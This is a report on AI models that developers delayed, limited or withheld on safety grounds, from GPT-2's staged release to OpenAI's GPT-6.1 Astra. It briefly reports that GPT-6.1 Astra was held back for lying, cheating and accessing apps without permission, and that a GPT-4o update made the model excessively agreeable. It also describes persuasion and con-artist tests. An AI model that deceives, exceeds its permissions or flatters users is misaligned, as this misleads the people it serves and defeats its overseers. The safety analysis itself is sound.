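# Frontier AI models delayed or withheld on stated safety grounds

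## The ways of holding back a model, and the cases in date order

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) normally release a new model soon after finishing it, because a model earns little until customers can use it. Since 2019, however, several have released a powerful working model late, in steps, only to chosen partners, or not at all, citing safety. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, did this with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019 and with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Google and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, have also done this.

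To *hold back* a model is to delay, limit or refuse the release of one that already works. A model can also be late because it is unfinished, because it performs worse than its developer hoped, or because the company lacks the computing power to serve it to millions of people. From outside, these delays look much like a delay for safety, so it helps to distinguish the *stated reason*, which is what the developer said, from any *rival explanation*, which is another cause that would account for the same delay.

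### What a developer releases, and whether it can take it back

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what any developer could build at the time. The standard changes quickly. GPT-2 met it in 2019 but is tiny compared with current models. Some well-known cases of holding back involve narrower tools, such as OpenAI's voice-cloning program Voice Engine and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Imagen. This report includes them because their developers faced the same choice and gave similar reasons.

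Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, copy it and train it further, for instance so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. A developer can keep the weights on its own computers and let people send requests to the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an *API* (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an *open-weight model*.

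A developer can withdraw a model that it hosts itself. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its flagship model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model excessively agreeable. The company reversed the change three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). It could do so because every user was reaching a copy on machines OpenAI controlled. A developer cannot recall open weights, because the copies sit on other people's machines, so a mistaken release is permanent. A later safety fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Hosting gives no protection, however, if someone steals the weights.

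When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card*, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and misalignment, which is roughly a model's tendency to act against its makers' intentions. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) includes a scorecard for four areas of risk. OpenAI's rule at the time allowed it to deploy only models that scored Medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, even though ordinary customers could not use the model. Much of the public evidence in the recent cases comes from system cards, which the developers write themselves.

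A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger required safeguards. The evaluation group METR compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and eleven had provisions for securing model weights.

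OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds called High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI may then deploy it only with sufficient safeguards. A model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

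Such documents let outsiders check whether a delayed model crossed a threshold and what the policy then required. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi (2026), however, takes the frameworks seriously but not literally in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz expects a company to redefine a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat a plainly risky model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically has not. California's Senate Bill 53 somewhat limits this discretion by requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Outsiders cannot check the older cases this way, because the first framework dates from September 2023, after the developers of GPT-2, LaMDA, DALL-E 2, Imagen, Claude and GPT-4 had made their decisions.

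### Five ways of holding back

Developers have held models back in five main ways.

- In a *staged release* the developer puts a model out in steps, such as smaller versions first, with time to watch for harm between steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2.
- *Limited access* means that selected partners use a model while the developer refuses it to the public. Anthropic chose this for Mythos Preview, because the model can exploit software flaws as well as find them, as MacRumors (2026) explained.
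- A *postponement* moves a planned release to a later date, named or not. OpenAI postponed its open-weight model twice in the summer of 2025.
- A *cancellation* is a decision that a particular model will never come out. GPT-6.1 Astra is the example, if press accounts of a cancellation are right.
- *Not launching first* means keeping a working model back while no rival has yet released a similar one. Anthropic had a version of Claude in 2022 and launched it only after ChatGPT had appeared.

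A developer can hold back the same model in several ways. OpenAI used a postponement, a staged release and limited access for GPT-6 Astra within about a month. It slowed the model's release in August 2026 because it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In September it gave the model to a limited set of organizations some days before its paying customers, and it kept the strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

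It can also be hard to tell whether a model has been postponed or cancelled. News reports described the same announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra differently. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay for the Associated Press. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, followed The Wall Street Journal in calling it a cancellation. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said, more carefully, that OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model. The difference is hard to determine partly because developers choose their own version numbers. A developer can drop one version, keep working, and release the next under a new number, and outsiders may never learn how much the two have in common.

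A government can also ask a developer to hold back a model. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 at first to a small set of government-approved organizations, according to RANE's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees about a limited rollout and hoped for a wider one a couple of weeks later. OpenAI's *Changelog*, which lists changes to its API, places GPT-5.6 directly after the entries for July 6.

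The table gives the twelve main cases, in the order in which the holding back began.

| Model | What the developer held back | Reason stated | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, February 2019) | The full-size version | Misuse for fake news, spam and impersonation | Larger versions in steps; full release in November 2019 |
| LaMDA (Google, from 2021) | Public use of a working chatbot | False, biased or harmful answers | Public debut in March 2023 inside Bard, after ChatGPT |
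| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | Open access to an image generator | Harmful and deceptive images | Open to all in September 2022 |
| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | The model, its code and any public demonstration | Misuse, and social bias learned from web data | Later versions in Google products from 2023 |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | The launch of a working chatbot | Safety research first; no wish to speed up a race | Launch in March 2023, after ChatGPT |
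| GPT-4 (OpenAI, August 2022) | A trained model, for about seven months | Time for safety tests and adjustments | Launch in March 2023 |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | General access to voice cloning | Imitation of real people, especially in an election year | Still only with chosen partners a year later |
| Open-weight model (OpenAI, June and July 2025) | The weights | More safety tests, for the second delay | Release in August 2025 as gpt-oss |
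| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | General availability | Ability to find and exploit software flaws | Still limited to select companies in August 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI, June 2026) | Wide release | A request from the US government | In the API after July 6, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August 2026) | The launch, and some internal work | Possible "critical" hacking ability | Launch from September 3, 2026, without the strongest cyber abilities |
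| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | A launch planned for October | Unauthorized behavior; it "didn't quite meet the bar" | No release; a GPT-6.2 model was in ChatGPT by November |

Nine of the twelve reached the public in some form, so holding back has usually meant a delay. Dates alone are little help in telling why a model was delayed. OpenAI, for example, postponed its open-weight model twice. A short item by Peters and Field (2025), in *Openai Archive*, reports the first postponement, from June to "later this summer," and doesn't mention safety. When OpenAI postponed the model again about four weeks later, Altman said the company needed more time to review high-risk areas, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*.

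Until 2024 developers mostly worried that people would misuse convincing text, pictures and voices. In 2026 they worried about models that could break into computer systems and, with GPT-6.1 Astra, about what the model did without permission. After restricting Mythos Preview, Anthropic also restricted later versions. When it launched Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, it reserved the accompanying Mythos 5.1 for chosen organizations, as the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) recounts.

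### Cases at the boundary

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025 as the largest of its Llama 4 models, still in training. In May The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had pushed the model back to the autumn or later because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. Meta gave no safety reason for the delay, so Behemoth does not belong in the table. It is still a useful comparison, because poor performance could also explain almost any other delay, and companies have little reason to admit it.

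Anthropic disclosed "Model 2" in a risk report in August 2026. By the company's account, the model worked well and staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, but there were no current plans to release it. Axios asked why for its article *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*. Anthropic gave no safety reason and said Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions in its "standard R&D process" that it does not intend to release.

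Mowshowitz suggested that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release, that Anthropic might fear speeding up its competitors, or that the model might simply be a specialist built for internal tasks. The published figures fit the last explanation fairly well. On a test of how far a model can substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the company's general index of ability, it led by only 1.5 points, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. Anthropic also has a "Model 1," broadly similar to the Mythos models and not meant for wide use either, which gives some support to the company's account of routine experiments. Anthropic may still have had a safety motive for not releasing Model 2, but it has not stated one, so the model does not count as withheld on stated safety grounds.

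The case also shows that a company can keep a model from the public and still use it, and may gain from being the only one that does. An analyst quoted by Axios argued that if the other leading companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach artificial general intelligence. Withholding a model keeps it from outsiders who might misuse it but does not address the risks of using it inside the company. This is why OpenAI's Critical threshold applies during development, and why OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra as well as expanding its tests.

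In the third boundary case, a developer gave a safety reason and then took it back. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT on February 2, 2025 (*Introducing deep research*, 2025), and published the system card on February 25. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists releasing the tool before its safety report among the moves that worried safety experts. Developers could not yet reach the model through the API. There was a plausible safety reason for this restriction, because an API would let developers automate the tool and run it at the scale a propaganda campaign would need.

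Based on wording in the system card, TechCrunch reported that month that OpenAI was keeping the model out of the API while it reconsidered how to assess persuasion, the risk that AI will change people's beliefs or get them to act. OpenAI then told TechCrunch that the wording was wrong and that its persuasion work was separate from its API plans. The persuasion section of OpenAI's *Deep research system card* now does not mention the API.

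The test results in the card would have made a weak case for the restriction anyway. OpenAI scored the model Medium for persuasion, which its rules allowed it to deploy, and argued that a slow, expensive tool with low usage limits was poorly suited to mass persuasion. In one test, the model played a con artist in a simulated conversation and got GPT-4o to hand over money 36% of the time. In another, it had to trick GPT-4o into saying a secret word. It succeeded in 24% of games, compared with 62% for o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI already offered through the API.

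OpenAI made deep research versions of its o3 and o4-mini models available through its API in June 2025, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models*. Deep research had launched in ChatGPT a little under five months earlier.

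## Releasing a model in stages: GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that continues any text it is given, but declined to publish the full version. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. It could write a page or more of fairly coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

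OpenAI's stated reason was the risk of large-scale misuse. It listed misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abuse and fake posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Disinformation campaigns already used fake accounts and dedicated teams of people, and OpenAI argued that programs like GPT-2 would make fake content cheaper to produce. It had no cases of this happening. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that waiting would limit how many organizations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

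### Four versions in nine months

OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes, measured by the number of *parameters*, or individual weights, in the model. The larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI considered them more open to misuse and published the smallest first.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text |
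| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, and a simple detector |
| August 20 | 774 million | A report on the release so far, and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector and an updated report |

OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those figures for the same models.

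*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes February as the first step of a staged release. The February announcement did not present it that way. OpenAI wrote that it was not releasing the trained model, and promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, which MIT Technology Review (2019) treated as a change of stance. OpenAI therefore seems to have worked out at least part of the method as it went along.

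### How the stages were meant to work

A developer can't take back weights once it has published them. A staged release lets the developer learn from a weaker model before publishing a stronger one, and it gives other people time to prepare, for instance by building detectors or becoming more skeptical of what they read.

In May OpenAI listed what it had considered before releasing the second version:

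- how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of model, and how much human help this took
- how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar
- signs of actual misuse, and experts' guesses about misuse that nobody could observe
- demand for the model for beneficial purposes
- advice from outside experts and affected groups

OpenAI did not say how much each factor counted or what result would halt the staged release. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, said OpenAI planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this. A safety framework like those introduced later would have defined a threshold in advance. Without one, outsiders could not tell whether a worrying result was serious enough to halt the release.

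Small models don't always show how larger ones will behave, so OpenAI also let a few outside researchers study the versions it was withholding. Researchers at Cornell University studied how readers respond to the model's text; those at the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism and extremism, how extremists might use the model; those at the University of Oregon, its biases; and those at the University of Texas at Austin, how well statistical methods detect its output.

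Under the template agreement, partners could use the model only for approved research and could not pass it on. They had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

This arrangement gave the public more information than a refusal would have, but OpenAI, which wanted to release the model, still chose who examined it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they reported unflattering results.

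### How convincing was the text?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. In an early study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of GPT-2's better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign might.

For a later survey, Kreps and McCain dropped the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all starting from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray text such as advertisements. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, read one story each. They rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the three ratings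 into a score from 1 to 10.

The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was small enough to be chance. The full model produced somewhat more stories that readers rated very highly, with 19 of 200 people giving it the top score, compared with 14 for the 774-million model. Some readers suspected "fake news," but none wrote that they thought a machine was the author. Solaiman and colleagues note that many people who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

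The survey covered a single news event and measured whether people found a story credible, not whether it changed their minds. It also did not measure how much time or money GPT-2 would save a propagandist, although cheaper disinformation was central to OpenAI's concern.

OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company was more inclined to publish the full model because it was only a small improvement on the third version, released in August. This reasoning depends on OpenAI having already released the third version. The full model scored only 0.19 points above the August version but 0.84 above the May version. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one could make a large change through several small steps.

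### Could anyone detect it?

OpenAI built its stronger detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model, to distinguish human-written text from GPT-2's. The main tests used 5,000 examples of each. The detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy.

That was below the 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy that OpenAI had estimated in August a practical detector would need. The bar was so high because most text online came from people. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would flag 50,000 genuine posts a day on a site that received a million of them. OpenAI concluded that its detector was not good enough to use alone and recommended combining it with human judgment and other information, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

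Detection also got harder as the models grew. With no restrictions on the models' word choice, a simpler detector from May correctly classified 88% of texts in a test with the smallest model and 74% with the largest. Short passages were also difficult, and the stronger detector needed around 70 English words to exceed 90% accuracy. People could try to avoid detection by training GPT-2 further on their own material. When OpenAI did this with Amazon reviews, the accuracy of another basic method fell to 76%.

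### Did anyone misuse it?

The Middlebury researchers showed that deliberate misuse was possible. They trained copies of GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing: right-wing, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. They generated about 50 texts with each copy and found that the vocabulary and themes mostly matched the ideology of the source material. The study did not test whether such texts would recruit or persuade anyone.

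To look for misuse, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but saw nobody carrying them out. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the February announcement and judged that the people involved had little technical understanding. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and by November OpenAI had still seen no strong evidence of misuse.

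This is decent evidence about amateurs and small-time spammers but weak evidence about governments or organized criminals, who don't usually plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this and add that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The public also had only the smaller versions for most of the period, so the absence of misuse could not show what people would do with the full model.

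Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the predictions in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. He also thought the harm had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected. The most disruptive use was probably one that OpenAI had not listed, the mass production of low-quality writing to make money online. Clark's explanation is that OpenAI imagined what a malicious organization as skilled as itself would do, whereas misuse spread only after simple tools such as ChatGPT had made the technology easy for anyone to use.

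The test results influenced the release less than the word "staged" might suggest. In August OpenAI released a larger version of the model, and in the same post wrote that the findings on credibility made it "generally more cautious" about releasing language models. In November it reported that the full model was convincing, that extremists could adapt it and that detection was difficult, but released it anyway. The arguments for release were the small gain over the previous version, the lack of visible misuse and others' ability to build the same thing by then.

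### Others build their own copies

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, predicted this the day after the announcement. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) estimated that training a copy would cost about $50,000 in rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected the delay to last at least a couple of months.

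By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University who had no previous experience with language models, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. The largest version OpenAI had released by then had 774 million parameters.

OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training text, so Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues collected a similar set of web pages from links that Reddit users had recommended. They adapted the code of Grover, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study fake news. They report in *OpenGPT-2* that the training used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided, and that the copy predicted text about as well as the original on most tests.

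They argued that withholding the model protected nobody because so many people could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI's later results partly undercut the second reason. RoBERTa, which does not generate text, detected GPT-2's output better than a GPT-2 model of equal size did. Defenders therefore needed examples of GPT-2's output more than the model itself, and OpenAI had published examples from all four model sizes in May. The weights would still have helped anyone studying what happens when an attacker retrains the model.

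The final wait, from August to November, is difficult to justify as a way of keeping the ability out of the wrong hands. Solaiman and colleagues concede that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could replicate the results. Other developers had released larger language models by November. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan anyway, to give the community an example of a complete staged release.

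Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 and announced plans to publish it, but sided with OpenAI and withheld it after talking with other researchers. Leahy explained in an *Addendum* that the copy was significantly worse than GPT-2, so the decision probably kept little from the public.

Withholding the model may have encouraged people to copy it. Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had published it, because fewer would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Nobody can test this, but Solaiman and colleagues report that the Brown group published partly to show that it could be done. The barrier to copying it would not have lasted anyway. By early 2026, training a model of GPT-2's standard cost about $73, down from about $43,000 in 2019, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026).

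### A publicity stunt?

Many academic specialists in language processing thought OpenAI was exaggerating. According to Howard, they complained that GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, and that the only reason to keep it secret was to generate hype. Howard himself thought GPT-2 was special, because every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it, but he was undecided about whether OpenAI should release it.

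OpenAI sought attention. According to Fortune (2025), it gave selected news outlets access to a demonstration version, while most researchers could not examine the full model. It also briefed journalists under embargo before the announcement. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* called this normal practice. The embargo helps explain why so many stories about a dangerous AI appeared on the same day.

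The press campaign could have served either a publicity stunt or OpenAI's stated aim of starting a public discussion, since both required publicity. The effort OpenAI made afterwards suggests that the staged release was not a stunt. It spent months negotiating research agreements, published findings that made its own detector look inadequate, and then released the full model for free.

The critics had a better case about the evidence. OpenAI warned of the danger before it had done most of the studies that might have supported the warning, unlike Anthropic with Mythos Preview in 2026. Clark later accepted that OpenAI had run too few experiments to justify its fear of each misuse. For instance, it had tested fake news on readers but had run no experiment on impersonation. The record fits a sincere worry backed by little evidence better than it fits a marketing trick, though it could have been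 both.

### Harm to open research, and practice for later models

In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, made the fullest case for publishing GPT-2. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it, but people who know that photographs can be faked are harder to fool. Zhang therefore wanted knowledge of text generators to spread as widely and quickly as possible.

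Zhang also argued that secrecy would damage research, because scientists build on one another's published code and models and need access to check surprising claims. If a laboratory as influential as OpenAI stopped sharing, others might follow. Zhang accepted a short delay for some deceptive technologies if the developer committed to a release date, but OpenAI never set a firm one. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, rejected the assumption that wider access to AI is good in itself.

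OpenAI expected that AI researchers would eventually need rules for publishing risky work, as biologists and computer security experts already did, and it defended the staged release as a way to try some out. This defense did not depend on GPT-2 being very dangerous. On this view, a fairly weak model was a good one to practice on because mistakes would do little harm. Howard found the comparison with computer security persuasive. A researcher who discovers a serious software flaw normally warns the people affected before publishing the details, to give them time to fix it.

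Some developers did follow the example in 2019. The makers of Grover released their model in steps, the start-up AI21 Labs published only a smaller version of its text generator, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, but coordination was still poor. OpenAI wrote that it had largely failed to find out how far other groups' copies had progressed, and Gokaslan and Cohen wrote that they had tried several times to contact GPT-2's creators without success.

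Developers later stopped releasing a model as a series of ever-larger versions. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how they began to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. The article quotes the engineer Chip Huyen, who thought in 2019 that staged release was not very useful for a model so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

Zhang was partly right to fear that the field would become more closed. OpenAI offered GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, through an API without publishing its weights, and it released no other open-weight language model until gpt-oss in 2025. The staged release of GPT-2 does not fully explain this, since a company that sells access to a model also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private. Other developers, including Meta, continued to publish their models' weights.

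OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 by publishing increasingly large versions. Later attempts at staged release have mostly widened access to a single model instead. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It first offered the model through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

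## Not launching first: Claude and LaMDA before ChatGPT

OpenAI held back GPT-2 because users might misuse it. In 2022 Anthropic had a working chatbot, the first Claude, and its leaders have since said that they held it back because of how other companies might respond. They thought a popular launch would show rivals and investors that chatbots could succeed. Rivals would then rush to release their own, with less time for safety work, and companies would build more powerful models sooner.

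Tests of Claude cannot settle whether this argument is right, because even a completely harmless model could have started a race. By contrast, OpenAI could measure how convincing GPT-2's text was, and a poor result would have weakened the case for withholding it. Judging the argument about Claude requires looking at how companies behaved and guessing what they would have done if Anthropic had launched first.

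Google also kept a working chatbot, LaMDA, from the public in these years, but gave other reasons. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is useful evidence about whether one company's launch can lead another to rush its own.

### Claude in 2022

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in early 2021. In its funding announcement that May, the company said it would first make research advances and then deploy systems based on them, according to dated notes in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. Its plans for products were vague. Co-founder Tom Brown recalled in a Y Combinator interview, *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), that the founders had not known whether they would make a product at all.

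Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). By the middle of that year, the company had a version that worked inside Slack, a workplace messaging app, according to a summary of the Y Combinator interview. Anthropic used the model for safety research and did not offer it to the public.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. On March 8, 2023, Anthropic wrote that it had begun deploying Claude, which suggests that some outsiders already had access. *Introducing Claude* (Willison, 2023) records the general launch on March 14, when Anthropic offered Claude and a second version, Claude Instant, through a web chat page and an API. The public got Claude about a year after Anthropic first trained it and three and a half months after ChatGPT.

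### How Anthropic's explanation developed

*Core views on AI safety*, which Anthropic published more than three months after ChatGPT's launch, is the closest thing to a record from the time. The company wrote that it generally did not publish work on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier abilities. It had chosen to use Claude for safety research instead of deploying it publicly, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

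In the same document, Anthropic warned that rapid progress might trigger competitive races and lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It did not say there that this fear was why it had held Claude back. A reader could reasonably connect the two, but the link was not made explicit until later.

Later accounts give several reasons:

- In July 2023 a reporter who had visited the company wrote that employees had feared how people might misuse the model (*Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI*).
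- In 2024 Amodei told TIME magazine about wanting to avoid a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, dates the decision to the summer of 2022 and adds that the company continued its internal safety testing.
- In August 2025 Brown gave two reasons, uncertainty about the effect on society and a lack of the computing infrastructure needed to serve many users.
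- In February 2026 Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic had feared it would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build the systems safely, as NDTV reported.

These reasons are compatible, and a company of about 50 people could easily have had all of them. But the race became the main explanation only after one had visibly begun. Anthropic's researchers had raised the underlying worry before ChatGPT, in a 2022 paper written when the company was about a year old. They warned that profit and prestige would push developers to deploy large models without knowing what the models could do. This supports Amodei's account of the company's thinking, but it does not show why the company held Claude back that summer.

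Anthropic also benefits from the story. Perrigo reports that many people in the AI safety community took the decision as a sign that the company put safety above money and acclaim. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses the term *costly signal* for a statement or action that will hurt the sender if it fails to follow through. Such signals are more believable than ordinary promises because faking them would hurt the sender. Anthropic's delay fits the idea imperfectly because the company had not publicly promised to wait, so it could have launched Claude in 2022 without breaking its word.

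The delay hurt Anthropic commercially, and Amodei believes it probably lost the company the lead in consumer AI. It is less clear whether Anthropic knew how much it was giving up. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even OpenAI, as Willison noted in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Anthropic may have expected to lose some attention and investment, but not that a chatbot would become the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

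### Google and LaMDA

Google had a capable chatbot well before Anthropic existed. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project around 2018, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper under its first name, Meena. Noam Shazeer, who had helped develop the Transformer, the type of model behind ChatGPT, then joined the project. The team trained the chatbot with more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications).

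The two engineers pressed Google to give outside researchers access to the chatbot, tried to get it into Google Assistant, and later asked for a public demonstration. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, the Meena team would have accepted a limited release like OpenAI's with GPT-2. Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, said Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the safety and fairness standards in the AI principles the company adopted in 2018.

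Google demonstrated LaMDA publicly in May 2021, when its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two recorded conversations at the company's annual conference. LaMDA answered questions as if it were Pluto in one and a paper airplane in the other. The Assistant team also ran experiments with it. Pichai asked De Freitas and Shazeer to stay but did not promise a public release, and late that year they left to found a chatbot company, Character.

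Google had good grounds for caution. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users got it to express support for Hitler, and some Google employees worried about a repeat. Tools built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. A Google spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a product that people could safely use every day. Google could test these concerns because they were about the model itself, unlike Anthropic's fear of a race.

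The rival explanation is that Google was protecting its business. Current and former employees told the reporters that executives feared public demonstrations would damage the company's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. Executives themselves admitted the concern about reputation. When employees asked at a staff meeting after ChatGPT's launch whether Google had missed an opportunity, Jeff Dean, its head of AI, replied that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google and that it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup," according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Gizmodo reported that Pichai made the same case.

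These motives are difficult to separate, because a chatbot that gives false or offensive answers harms both its users and its owner's reputation. One episode points more towards reputation. Blake Lemoine, an engineer Google fired in 2022 after he claimed LaMDA was sentient, said the company had considered releasing a version at its conference that May but dropped the idea when his claim began causing controversy inside Google. If so, an embarrassing dispute stopped the release, rather than a new safety finding. However, Lemoine was in conflict with Google and is the only named source for the story.

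Google's response to ChatGPT is more revealing. In December 2022, its executives declared a "Code Red" to focus on AI. On February 6, 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA's technology. The company said it often reassesses its conditions for releasing products and, given so much excitement, wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The news report *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* describes unease over the lower standards Google applied to Bard.

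Google said it had improved LaMDA's safety and accuracy over the years, so Bard differed from the chatbot it had refused to release in 2020. But Dean had defended the slow approach only about two months before Google announced Bard. Competition changed a great deal in that time, and Google gave no sign that the model's safety had. Google's safety standards were probably a real obstacle to release in 2020 and 2021, but the company was willing to relax them once waiting risked losing ground to competitors.

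### Would a launch have started a race?

Google's response to ChatGPT is the best support for the first part of Anthropic's argument. ChatGPT led Google, a large and cautious company, to release a chatbot it had withheld for years. Microsoft added OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine, then had to limit the length of chats after users reported disturbing conversations. Both companies' demonstrations that February contained factual errors. The harm was minor, but Anthropic says it feared this kind of haste.

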